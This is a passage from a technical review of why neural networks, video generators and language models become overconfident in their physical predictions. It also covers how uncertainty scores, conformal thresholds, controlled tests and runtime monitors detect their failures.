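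Layer normalization would not make this prediction more accurate. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In small tests that included a quadratic curve, plain networks continued the local trend, while the predictions of networks with layer normalization soon flattened out. A network whose prediction stayed near 4.9 metres would be about 39 metres short at 3 seconds, twice the error of the straight line.

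Xu and colleagues also found that ReLU networks extrapolate well if the true relation is linear and the training data cover every direction. Giving the network *t*² instead of *t* would make the falling-object relation linear. With suitable non-linear steps built in, their networks could also predict the motion of several interacting bodies outside the training range, but the designer has to know which steps to build in.

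### What the training loss leaves out

A network that learns to give one best prediction has no way to indicate how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose a ball lands on a ridge and rolls 1 metre to the left or 1 metre to the right, with equal chances. Training on squared error favours the average of the two outcomes, so the network predicts that the ball will stay on the ridge, even though it always rolls off.

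Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) explains that losses of this kind are lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If one in 50 training towers with an overhang of 0.9 had a counterweight that kept it standing, the best output for the one-measurement network would be a 98% probability of falling. The network would be calibrated over all those towers and still confidently wrong about every counterweighted one.

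If the training data contain no counterweights, the loss favours even higher confidence. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* proves that once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its outputs by a number above 1 always lowers its loss, as the 2023 paper shows in a short theorem. Changing the 10 in the tower formula to 20 has this effect:

| Tower | Correct answer | Confidence in a fall, before and after | Loss, before and after |
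|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang 0.6, in training | Falls | 73%, 88% | 0.31, 0.13 |
| Overhang 0.9 with counterweight, not in training | Stands | 98%, 99.97% | 4.0, 8.0 |

The loss on the counterweighted tower doubles, but this does not affect training because the tower is not in the training data. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) argues that training with cross-entropy enlarges a network's outputs for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Developers can limit this growth with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, but that limit also does not depend on how familiar a scene is.

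A network can also learn to predict the spread of possible outcomes. One trained on thrown balls might predict each landing point to within 10 centimetres, because that was the usual scatter in its training throws. On the Moon the same throw would go about six times as far, but the network would have had no training examples from which to learn a wider spread. In the image tasks of *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), learned aleatoric uncertainty did not increase on unfamiliar data, while a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty did. Training a model to report its epistemic uncertainty directly is difficult, because the losses proposed for this purpose reward it for reporting more or less confidence than it should, as *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) found.

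### When confidence does fall

Networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, although the loss does not require it. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested image and text networks on eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards the single answer that would minimize the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a tower classifier trained on equal numbers of standing and falling towers, that answer is a 50% chance of falling. Networks that predicted a spread also predicted a wider one as the inputs became less familiar, contrary to the 2017 result.

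The researchers traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activations, so the output depended mostly on constants that the network adds to every input. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network.

A counterweighted tower may well be another exception. It has ordinary blocks and a large overhang, so it could activate the network as strongly as a familiar falling tower. Unlike rotated digits and noisy photographs, it does not look strange. The study did not test physical scenes.

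Even when a model's confidence falls, it may remain higher than its accuracy. If accuracy on changed towers dropped to 51% and confidence dropped from 95% to 80%, the model would still be overconfident by 29 percentage points.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on familiar photographs. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, their calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe changes.

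Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in the newer models too. Their calibration improved partly because this rise offset their initial underconfidence. Rescaling EVA's confidence to suit familiar photographs raised its calibration error on the most corrupted ones by 0.034. The ranking of designs also changed on four sets of medical images, so good calibration on web photographs does not guarantee good calibration on block towers.

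### Sharp videos of wrong physics

Video generators learn to produce clips that resemble their training videos. A diffusion model does this by predicting the noise added to a clip, and its loss averages the error over the whole clip. A ball 20 pixels wide covers about 0.12% of a 512-by-512-pixel frame. Drawing it in the wrong place changes about twice that area, much less than a slight blur over the background would, so the error adds little to the average. Most generators work on compressed frames, but the imbalance is similar. A generator that uses one wrong rate of fall for each random seed can therefore draw the fall as sharply as a correct one.

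A generator might still assign wrong physics a low likelihood. In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 generators, using pairs of simulated clips that looked alike except that one broke a physical law. They added the same noise to both clips and treated a smaller error in predicting the noise as a sign of higher likelihood.

For dropped balls, the generators assigned the impossible clip at least as high a likelihood as the possible one in 38% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For pendulums, the range was 13% to 70%. HunyuanVideo had the lowest average across all 12 kinds of scene, at 43.6%. For many of these events, the model's likelihood would be a poor indicator of error.

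*Proprio* (2026) found a stronger signal in a version of Wan 2.2. The model's internal score ranked a real video above one of the model's own physical failures in 37 of 45 pairs. The researchers chose the pairs by hand, and each pair compared filmed footage with generated footage, so the score may reflect differences other than physics. Viewers cannot see this score in the finished clip.

### Post-training in language models

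A base language model, which has learned only to predict text, can be well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on mathematics and trivia. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, so pretraining seems to matter more than size for calibration.

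One proposed explanation for why models are calibrated on familiar questions is that cross-entropy loss penalizes miscalibration. If a model gave its main answer 70% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, lowering that answer's probability would reduce the loss. Pretraining should find this simple improvement, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer.

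Post-training changes what the model learns to optimize. Suppose the evidence in a picture gives a tower a 70% chance of standing, and each correct answer earns 1 point. A model that answers "stands" 70% of the time and "falls" 30% of the time earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points on average, while a model that always answers "stands" earns 0.7 points. Training on this reward favours giving the same answer every time, even though that answer is wrong for three in ten such towers. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used this reward for stability judgments.

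In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how rewarding correct answers affects a model's confidence in mathematics. When they trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with this reward, the average probability the model gave to its whole response rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

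Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward as a single one, so the paper's proof goes too far in claiming that the best solution must put all its probability on one correct response. The paper's argument about unfamiliar cases is more convincing. A model that is nearly certain about one input will be nearly certain about very similar ones, even when a small change reverses the right answer. In Ferrara's seesaw scenes, for example, a slightly wider counterweight changes who survives.

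Calibration also depends on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base Mistral model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers. Reasoning step by step made base models underconfident in mathematics, while post-trained models that reasoned this way were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on competition problems.

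Benchmark scoring also discourages models from expressing doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing Kalai and colleagues, notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A model therefore scores higher by guessing whether a tower will fall, which earns half a point on average, than by admitting it is unsure.

When reasoning models state their confidence in words, they mostly give a few high values, and this pattern persists through reinforcement learning even when the reward includes calibration (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). The training works on the model's own responses, so it can rarely reward a stated confidence of 30% if the model almost never gives one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*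 (2026) found that models are also overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers.

In vision-language models, stated confidence can be largely independent of the image. Yang and colleagues replaced the visual content, the reasoning or the answer with a very different alternative and found that confidence often changed little. Training the models for better calibration made this more common. Models can also be confidently wrong because they misread the image. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed wrong answers with confidence above 0.40 and found that the most common cause was a visual detail the model had misperceived or invented.

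Direct evidence on physical questions is scarcer and does not all point to overconfidence. *NICE FACT* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open vision-language models on numerical questions about motion in videos. The models gave their top answers very low probability whether or not those answers were accurate, so they were poorly calibrated but not highly confident in wrong answers. This measure may also understate confidence, because a model that is confident a speed is about 7 metres per second can divide its probability among 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1. However, the models also gave little probability to values near the correct one.

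*Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning* (Yu, Niu and He, 2026) describes estimates of speed, duration and acceleration that stay stable across repeated samples but are wrong. Some of them follow expectations drawn from the text of the question rather than the motion in the video.

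## Detecting failures from the model's own uncertainty

A failure detector gives each prediction a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of wrong predictions that trigger the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that trigger it. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a detector that always raises the alarm catches every failure but also flags every correct prediction. The detectors below compute their scores from the model's own outputs and internal features, so they can run before the right answer is known.

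### Output probabilities

The cheapest score is the probability that a classifier already gives its answer. If that probability is usually too high, a developer can lower it by temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017. The method divides every output *z* by one number, *T*, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer picks the *T* that works best on held-out examples with known answers. If two outputs differ by 2.9, *T* = 1 gives 95% confidence and *T* = 2 gives 81%.

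With only two possible answers, rescaling doesn't improve failure detection, because it changes the confidences but keeps their order. A detector that catches the same failures as before will also raise the same false alarms. Rescaling also applies the same *T* to familiar and unfamiliar scenes. In the earlier example, the model's confidence was 95% on both familiar and changed towers, so no value of *T* could separate them.

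A threshold cannot separate good answers from bad ones if a model gives both low probabilities, as the vision-language models tested by Lan and colleagues did. Their remedy is to favour a candidate number *u* when nearby numbers are also probable:

$$\tilde P(u) \propto P(u)^{\alpha}\,\rho(u)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here ρ(*u*) is the average probability of the neighbouring numbers divided by *P*(*u*), and α sets the weight of the original probability. The method improved all six models on the researchers' own calibration metrics, which do not measure how many wrong answers it would flag.

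### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a set of models that learn the same task from different random starting points. If model *m* gives a tower a probability *p*ₘ of falling, the disagreement among *M* models is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their entropies:

$$D = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

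Entropy measures uncertainty, here in units called nats. It is 0 for a certain outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at a probability of 50%.

| Probabilities of a fall | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.50, 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.282 | 0.411 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.002 |

In the first row, the models have learned different things about the tower, and their disagreement of 0.41 nats clearly indicates epistemic uncertainty. In the second, they all predict a toss-up. The third row gives no warning, whether the models are right or share a shortcut. For example, if all three use only the overhang to predict whether a counterweighted tower will stand, they will all wrongly predict that it falls.

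For models that predict a position or speed, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual score, the average squared distance from the ensemble's mean prediction:

$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\bigl\lVert \hat f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\bigr\rVert^2$$

where *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *f̂*ₘ the prediction of model *m*, and μ the mean. This score can also miss a shared error. Several networks trained only on short falls could all extrapolate in a straight line, as described earlier, and agree on nearly the same wrong distance for a longer fall.

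*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested an ensemble of five predictors that forecast the motion of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, disagreement between the predictors had a rank correlation of 0.90 with forecast error, so it was good at identifying the worst forecasts. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of true values fell within one standard deviation of the forecast, compared with the roughly 68% expected from a calibrated spread.

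The ensemble's design explains part of the gap. The five predictors share most of one network, so their predictions cannot differ over anything the shared part leaves out. The software also feeds their average prediction back to all five at each step, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own forecasts, coverage rose to 33%. Rescaling the spread separately for each forecast length restored coverage at one standard deviation but not at two.

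Each predictor also outputs a standard deviation, σ, of its own, but this is no substitute for disagreement. Training draws a random sample around the predicted mean μ and penalizes its squared distance from the true value *y*. With ε as standard random noise, the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\bigr]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

The predictor can always reduce this penalty by making σ smaller, so training pushes σ towards zero however uncertain the motion is. Singh's data came from ten 20-second recordings of one robot with one gait, so even the correlation of 0.90 was measured over a narrow range of motion.

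Disagreement among predictors can stop tracking their error when the motion becomes unfamiliar. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied five predictors of a simulated running robot. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error for actions typical of the task, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, for random actions.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way this happens. The study used world models that predict a compressed description of a scene, and started some predictions from unfamiliar states. Disagreement within the ensemble was high at first but soon fell to the level seen for familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing. The predicted states had apparently drifted towards familiar ones, where the ensemble agrees. Similarly, Kang and colleagues' generators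 changed a ball's speed towards one in the training clips.

The researchers defined unfamiliar states as those with the highest disagreement, so some decline in disagreement was likely whatever the model did. But that selection does not explain why disagreement stayed low in predictions from familiar states, where errors also accumulated.

### Distance from the training data

Another score measures how far a scene's internal features, **f**(*x*), lie from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance, which researchers adapted for this purpose in 2018, is

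$$d(x)=\sqrt{(\mathbf{f}(x)-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{f}(x)-\boldsymbol\mu)}$$

where **μ** is the average of the training features and **Σ** describes their spread. With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average.

The simple network described earlier measures only the overhang of the second block. If the training overhangs average 0.3 of a block width with a standard deviation of 0.2, a two-block tower with an overhang of 0.9 has a distance of 3 standard deviations from the mean. That would probably trigger an alarm, although the network correctly predicts a fall. The leaning tower with its blocks at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 has a distance of only 0.5, which is typical of the training data, but the network wrongly gives it a 73% chance of standing.

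In Vakalis's tests on two other families of models, distance ranked errors less well than disagreement did, with rank correlations of 0.521 against 0.776 in one family and 0.140 against 0.417 in the other. An equal-weight combination of the two scores had helped slightly on the models used to develop it, but did slightly worse than disagreement alone on both new families.

### Conformal prediction

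All these scores need a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from *n* calibration cases on which the model worked properly. To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the developer sorts their scores and uses the *k*th smallest as the threshold, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks above the 90th is therefore at most 10%. The method makes no assumption about how the model works, but it guarantees only the false alarm rate. If the score doesn't respond to failures, the threshold will let them through.

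In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared several scores for detecting failures on a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They trained a world model on normal runs only and used the average standard deviation of its predictions as the uncertainty score. Most failures were dropped cables. They set all the thresholds to target a false alarm rate of 15%.

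| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| Estimated likelihood of the features | 91.3% | 13.2% |
| Distance to nearest normal example | 55.2% | 19.3% |
| Random score | 25.7% | 44.7% |

These rates are averages over 32 ways of splitting the data, but each test had only nine failures and seven normal runs. The small difference between the first two scores is therefore unreliable, though the distance score differs from both by much more. The calibration sets were also small. A threshold based on seven runs cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below one in eight, because even if it is set at the highest of the seven scores, a new normal run has a one in eight chance of exceeding it.

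Ward and colleagues also tested altered physics in a simulation where the task is to push a T-shaped block into a slot. Uncertainty was generally higher after they recoloured the block, halved its friction or removed friction entirely. The model receives a short history of images and movements, so the effect of friction could show in the block's motion, whereas a picture of a tower gives a detector no such evidence.

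The conformal guarantee fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. If calibration on Earth shows that 90% of the thrown balls in the earlier example land within 10 centimetres of the prediction, the margin will still be 10 centimetres on the Moon, where nearly every ball would land outside it. Smaller changes matter too. Ward and colleagues list wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot as reasons to recalibrate or use adaptive thresholds.

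One correction, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones. It helps when the mix of scenes changes but the same scene still leads to the same outcome. It cannot correct for a change in gravity, because the same throw then has a different outcome. It also needs some relevant calibration cases, so it cannot correct for the effect of a counterweight if none of the calibration towers has one.

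Adaptive conformal prediction instead changes the target error rate after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here err is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how quickly the method adjusts. Each miss widens the next range. After enough lunar throws, the range would cover most landings, but only once the early misses had been observed. The method also controls the long-run error rate rather than the risk of any one prediction.

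Some robot failure detectors use a threshold that varies during a task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) sets this threshold using only successful calibration runs, so a difficult moment in a normal task doesn't automatically raise an alarm. The varying threshold accounts for expected changes within a task but not for changes between the calibration runs and later use.

### Confidence for each region of a video

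A large video generator takes a lot of compute to run, and training several for an ensemble is usually impractical. C3, the method in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead uses the small added network mentioned earlier. The generator continues a scene from an opening frame and a list of a robot's actions, working on a compressed version of the video. The added network takes the generator's internal features as input and outputs one confidence value, *q*, for each element of the compressed video.

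During training, an element counts as accurate if its generated value, *x̂*, is close enough to the true one, *x**:

$$y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\hat x-x^*|\le\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One version of C3 minimizes the Brier score, (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the predicted probability that an element is accurate and *y* is 1 if it is accurate and 0 if not. If 70% of elements with similar features are accurate, the average score is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. The loss therefore trains the network to output the fraction of such elements that are accurate. A colour map then turns these values into a video, with red marking regions where uncertainty about the match to the real video is high. In one example, a green object appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper, and the map showed it in red.

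The researchers built versions with a fixed error tolerance ε, with several ranges of error, and with a tolerance that the user can choose. The version with the user-chosen tolerance had an expected calibration error of 0.073 on held-out videos from DROID, a collection of robot recordings. To test it outside the training distribution, they took a model trained on another collection, Bridge, and filmed 50 new robot runs, ten each with a changed background, lighting, clutter, target object or gripper appearance. The calibration error on these runs was 0.0998.

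The two figures come from models with different training data, so their difference does not measure the effect of the unfamiliar scenes. The researchers report only a very small loss of calibration compared with familiar Bridge scenes. None of the changes altered a physical law, and the researchers chose light attachments for the gripper to keep its motion much the same. The test shows that C3 can remain calibrated when a scene looks new, but not whether it does so when familiar-looking objects move differently.

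Good calibration also did not make confidence a strong guide to individual errors. On Bridge, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.373 for the fixed tolerance and −0.172 for the adjustable one. For the version with several ranges, the correlation was positive, the wrong direction, until the researchers capped the errors at 0.2, which brought it to −0.130. That result is statistically significant, as even a weak correlation can be with thousands of elements per video, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in error.

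C3's confidence carries some information about individual errors, but in one comparison a simpler method was at least as informative. That method generates several videos from the same input and uses their variance as the uncertainty. The variance had a correlation of 0.42 with error, compared with −0.36 for C3's confidence, which should fall as error rises. C3's main advantage is that it needs only one video.

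### Vague prompts and missing knowledge

Variation between videos can simply mean that a prompt left something open. S-QUBED, the method that Mei and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to separate this from missing knowledge. It treats generation as two steps: the user's prompt, ℓ, leads to a more detailed prompt, *Z*, which leads to a video, *V*. The total uncertainty is

$$h(V\mid \ell)=\underbrace{h(Z\mid \ell)}_{\text{vague prompt}}+\underbrace{h(V\mid Z)}_{\text{missing knowledge}}$$

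where *h* is entropy for continuous quantities. Strictly, the right-hand side is the entropy of the detailed prompt and the video together. If several detailed prompts led to the same video, the sum would overstate how much the videos vary. The separate terms can still be useful.

To estimate the first term, a language model writes ten detailed prompts that fit the original, such as "a cat napping on a couch" for "a cat napping". Another model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. S-QUBED fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, to the ten embeddings and calculates its entropy. For the second term, S-QUBED generates ten videos from each detailed prompt, or 100 videos per estimate. It embeds the videos, calculates the entropy of each set of ten in the same way, and averages the results.

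The researchers tested S-QUBED by having the generator Cosmos-Predict2 produce about 40,000 videos from captions in two video collections, Panda-70M and VidGen-1M. They measured accuracy as how closely each generated video resembled the real one, using CLIP, a model that compares images and text. Higher total uncertainty was associated with lower accuracy at the 99% significance level on Panda-70M, but only at the 89.9% level on VidGen-1M, short of the usual 95%.

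Each term was tested separately on prompts for which the other term was low. The missing-knowledge term was related to accuracy at the 98.3% confidence level on Panda-70M and 91.7% on VidGen-1M. The levels for the vague-prompt term were 94.5% and 92.3%. These results modestly support the method, but they do not include detection rates or false-alarm rates.

The choice of CLIP also favours the method somewhat. The researchers tried four accuracy measures on ten prompts ranked by vagueness and chose CLIP because only its scores were significantly related to that ranking. More importantly for physics, CLIP mostly measures whether the right things appear. A clip in which a ball falls at half the correct rate could score almost as well as a correct one.

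S-QUBED's ability to detect such a fault depends on how the fault varies across seeds. Khanbayov and Kurban found that CogVideoX produced different rates of fall with different seeds, which could raise S-QUBED's missing-knowledge score if the video comparison is sensitive enough to speed. The same generator's nearly perfect bounces would not raise the score, because they hardly varied.

### Repeated answers and stated confidence

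Repeated sampling is the usual approach for language models. For numerical answers, Yu and colleagues convert the spread into a stability score:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_{\log}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the answers. If a model estimates a speed three times as 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 metres per second, *s* is 0.99, even if the true speed is 14.

The tests used questions about size, speed and acceleration in videos, which 20 vision-language models answered. Each detector accepted half of each model's answers. The table shows how often each detector rejected stable but wrong answers, and how often it rejected comparable correct ones.

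| Method | Stable wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Agreement between samples and between prompts | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Eight scores, equal weights | 42.4% | 27.7% |
| Eight scores, weights set by hand | 40.9% | 27.3% |

The first result follows largely from the definition, because a method that detects instability cannot find stable errors. The eight-score methods also remove the video, or keep it and change a number in the question. They catch more of these errors but reject over a quarter of the correct answers. Over all questions, with half the answers accepted, the hand-weighted method raised average accuracy by only 0.002 over simple agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1.

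Changing a number in the question is an uncertain test, because the right answer may depend on that number. If the question gives a ball's size to set the scale, doubling the size should double the estimated speed. This may help explain why the hand-weighted method rejected 95.8% of the wrong answers that followed the changed number but kept only 11.1% of the comparable correct ones.

Asking a model how confident it is takes less compute than sampling it repeatedly. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that vision-language models systematically overstated their confidence, although o3 and o4-mini, which can reason about images, were better calibrated than the others. Both models are now old, and the calibration curves come from visual mathematics tasks rather than physical prediction.

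A model can also signal uncertainty by requesting more evidence. In *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), models were given the result of one experiment, such as how far a block slid, and had to either answer a question about a new trial or choose another measurement first. The best of six open models made both decisions correctly for only 5.9% of image pairs. Some errors came from misreading measurements or using the wrong response format, so the figure does not solely measure how well models detect missing evidence.

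### Failures without a signal

These methods work best when an unfamiliar scene changes the model's features or makes its predictions vary, as new lighting, strange objects and conflicting rates of fall can. A leaning tower that looks familiar may do neither. Its distance from the training data is then small, ensemble members that share the same shortcut agree, and repeated samples give the same answer. A conformal threshold cannot help, because it only divides cases by the scores it receives.

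Combining detectors adds little if they all depend on features that omit the deciding fact. For example, resampling would not have exposed the error in the generator that turned every blue ball into a blue square. Finding that error requires comparing the model's predictions with outside information, such as the object's shape in the opening frames.

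## Detecting failures by controlled tests and by watching what happens

Before a model goes into use, a tester can try it on scenes with known answers. Once it is in use, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens.

### Test scenes with known answers

A controlled test changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. For example, a tester can show a model pictures of two towers of four equal cubes, with each cube offset to the right of the one below by 0.24 cube widths in the first tower and 0.26 in the second. By the support rule, such a tower falls once the offset exceeds 0.25, so only the second falls. The pictures are almost identical, but a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong about one of them. The tester should also record the model's confidence to see whether it drops near the tipping point.

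The reverse test changes how a scene looks without changing its physics. A tester can also mirror or rescale a scene, which either leaves the right answer unchanged or changes it in a known way. A test plan that ignores air resistance could combine these changes as follows.

| Change | Tower judge | Falling-object predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One physical quantity | Offset of 0.24 becomes 0.26: "stands" should become "falls" | Earth's gravity becomes the Moon's: a 1-metre fall should take 1.1 s, not 0.45 s |
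| Appearance only | New colours and lighting: same answer | New colour and background: same motion |
| Mirror image | Same answer, opposite direction of fall | Mirrored path, same timing |
| Scale | Every length doubled: same answer | Four times the height: twice the time |
| Misleading cue | Counterweight added to an overhanging block: "falls" should become "stands" | Heavier ball: same time |

Mirroring and rescaling are useful when nobody can calculate the right answer, as with a heap of irregular stones. If a model predicts that the heap will stand and its mirror image will fall, at least one prediction is wrong. If the predictions agree, both may still be wrong. The simple network described earlier, which measures only the overhang, would pass the colour, mirror and scale tests and still misjudge the counterweighted tower. The plan therefore needs scenes in which the cue and the rule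 conflict, like the hard towers of Fuchs and colleagues.

The model must also have access to the quantity that changes. Swapping a wooden cube for a lead one painted to match could make a tower fall, but a picture would not show the difference, so a wrong answer would not be evidence of a flaw in the model's reasoning. A gravity test has to state the value, as PhysWeep and PhysResponse did, or show enough of an object's fall for the model to infer it.

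Ward and colleagues came close to a matched test of a failure detector. In their block-pushing simulation, they changed only the block's colour in two sets of 512 runs and only its friction in two more. But they chose every change because it made the robot fail, so either the failure or the new colour alone could have triggered an alarm on a recoloured block. Recoloured runs in which the robot still succeeded would show which it was. The researchers acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, may set off false alarms.

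### How many cases a test needs

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 cases, the limit is 1.0%. One failure raises it to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

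The test cases have to be independent. Fuchs and colleagues rendered each of their towers from 16 angles, and at that rate 300 pictures would show only 19 towers. If the model tends to get all the pictures of a tower right or all of them wrong, the test effectively has 19 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 15%. A developer who repairs the model after a failure also needs new cases, because passing the old ones may show only that the repair fitted them.

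The limit applies only to the mix of scenes in the test. If 15 of the 300 towers have counterweights, a perfect score limits the failure rate on counterweighted towers to 18%, not 1%. A tester who never thought of counterweights would have no limit for them, however many ordinary towers the test included.

### Comparing a prediction with the outcome

Monitoring a model during use can catch changes that nobody foresaw. It uses the same kind of prediction error as many violation-of-expectation tests, but the observed event really happened, so a large error means the model or the measurement is wrong.

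Suppose a model predicts the fall of a ball as if gravity were 6 m/s² when it is really 9.8. If the ball starts from rest, the gap between its predicted and true positions after *t* seconds is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(9.8-6)\,t^2 = 1.9\,t^2 \text{ metres}$$

A camera tracks the ball with random errors that have a standard deviation of about 1 cm. After 0.05 seconds the gap is about 0.5 cm, too small to distinguish from tracking error. After 0.2 seconds it is 7.6 cm, which is unmistakable.

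The alarm threshold determines how soon the monitor reacts. At 60 frames per second, the monitor makes 12 comparisons in the first 0.2 seconds, and tracking error can trigger an alarm at any of them. The table assumes that the errors are normally distributed and independent between frames.

| Threshold | Time for the gap to reach it | Chance of a false alarm in 12 frames if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
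| 1 cm | 0.07 s | 99% |
| 2 cm | 0.10 s | 43% |
| 3 cm | 0.13 s | 3% |
| 4 cm | 0.15 s | less than 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 cm almost eliminates false alarms and delays detection by only about 0.04 seconds. That delay is too long for a short drop, though, because a ball dropped from 10 cm lands after 0.14 seconds, before the gap reaches 4 cm.

The length of each prediction also affects whether the error can be detected. If the model restarts from the ball's true position and speed at every frame, the wrong gravity shifts the next position by only 0.05 cm, too little to detect in any single comparison. Over longer predictions this error builds up, but so do the model's ordinary small errors.

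Some checks need no observation of real events. In free fall, the sum of a ball's kinetic and potential energy stays constant. If a dropped ball in a predicted clip rebounds above its starting height with nothing to push it, its energy has increased without a source, and a program can reject the clip. The same check would detect the gravity error. After a predicted fall of 1 metre, each kilogram of the ball has gained 6 joules of kinetic energy but lost 9.8 joules of potential energy, so 3.8 joules are missing.

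The energy check works only if the program uses the true value of gravity. If it estimated gravity from the predicted clip, it would get 6 m/s² and the energy would balance. Missing energy doesn't always mean the clip is wrong, since friction and soft landings absorb energy. A clip can also conserve energy and still be wrong, as in CogVideoX's nearly perfect bounces.

A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with those of a simple simulator. For a tower, a short program that applies the support rule is enough. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Video World Models* that physics simulators rely on simplifying assumptions and handle deformable objects poorly, so the method suits blocks better than towels or cables. The simulator also needs the objects' positions as input. If these come from the same faulty vision system that the model uses, both can produce the same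 wrong answer.

### Robot failure detectors

Most of the evidence on monitoring during use comes from robots. A robot's policy is the network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into actions. It usually plans a short sequence of actions at a time. The detectors below flag failed tasks whatever the cause, so their scores only partly reflect errors in physical prediction.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a system that combines two failure detectors. The first, STAC, compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan that covers the same moments. If one plan takes the robot to the left of an obstacle and the next takes it to the right, the plans conflict. STAC adds up these conflicts and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful runs. But a robot can also follow a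 bad plan consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. The second detector, a vision-language model, uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress, so it can catch these failures.

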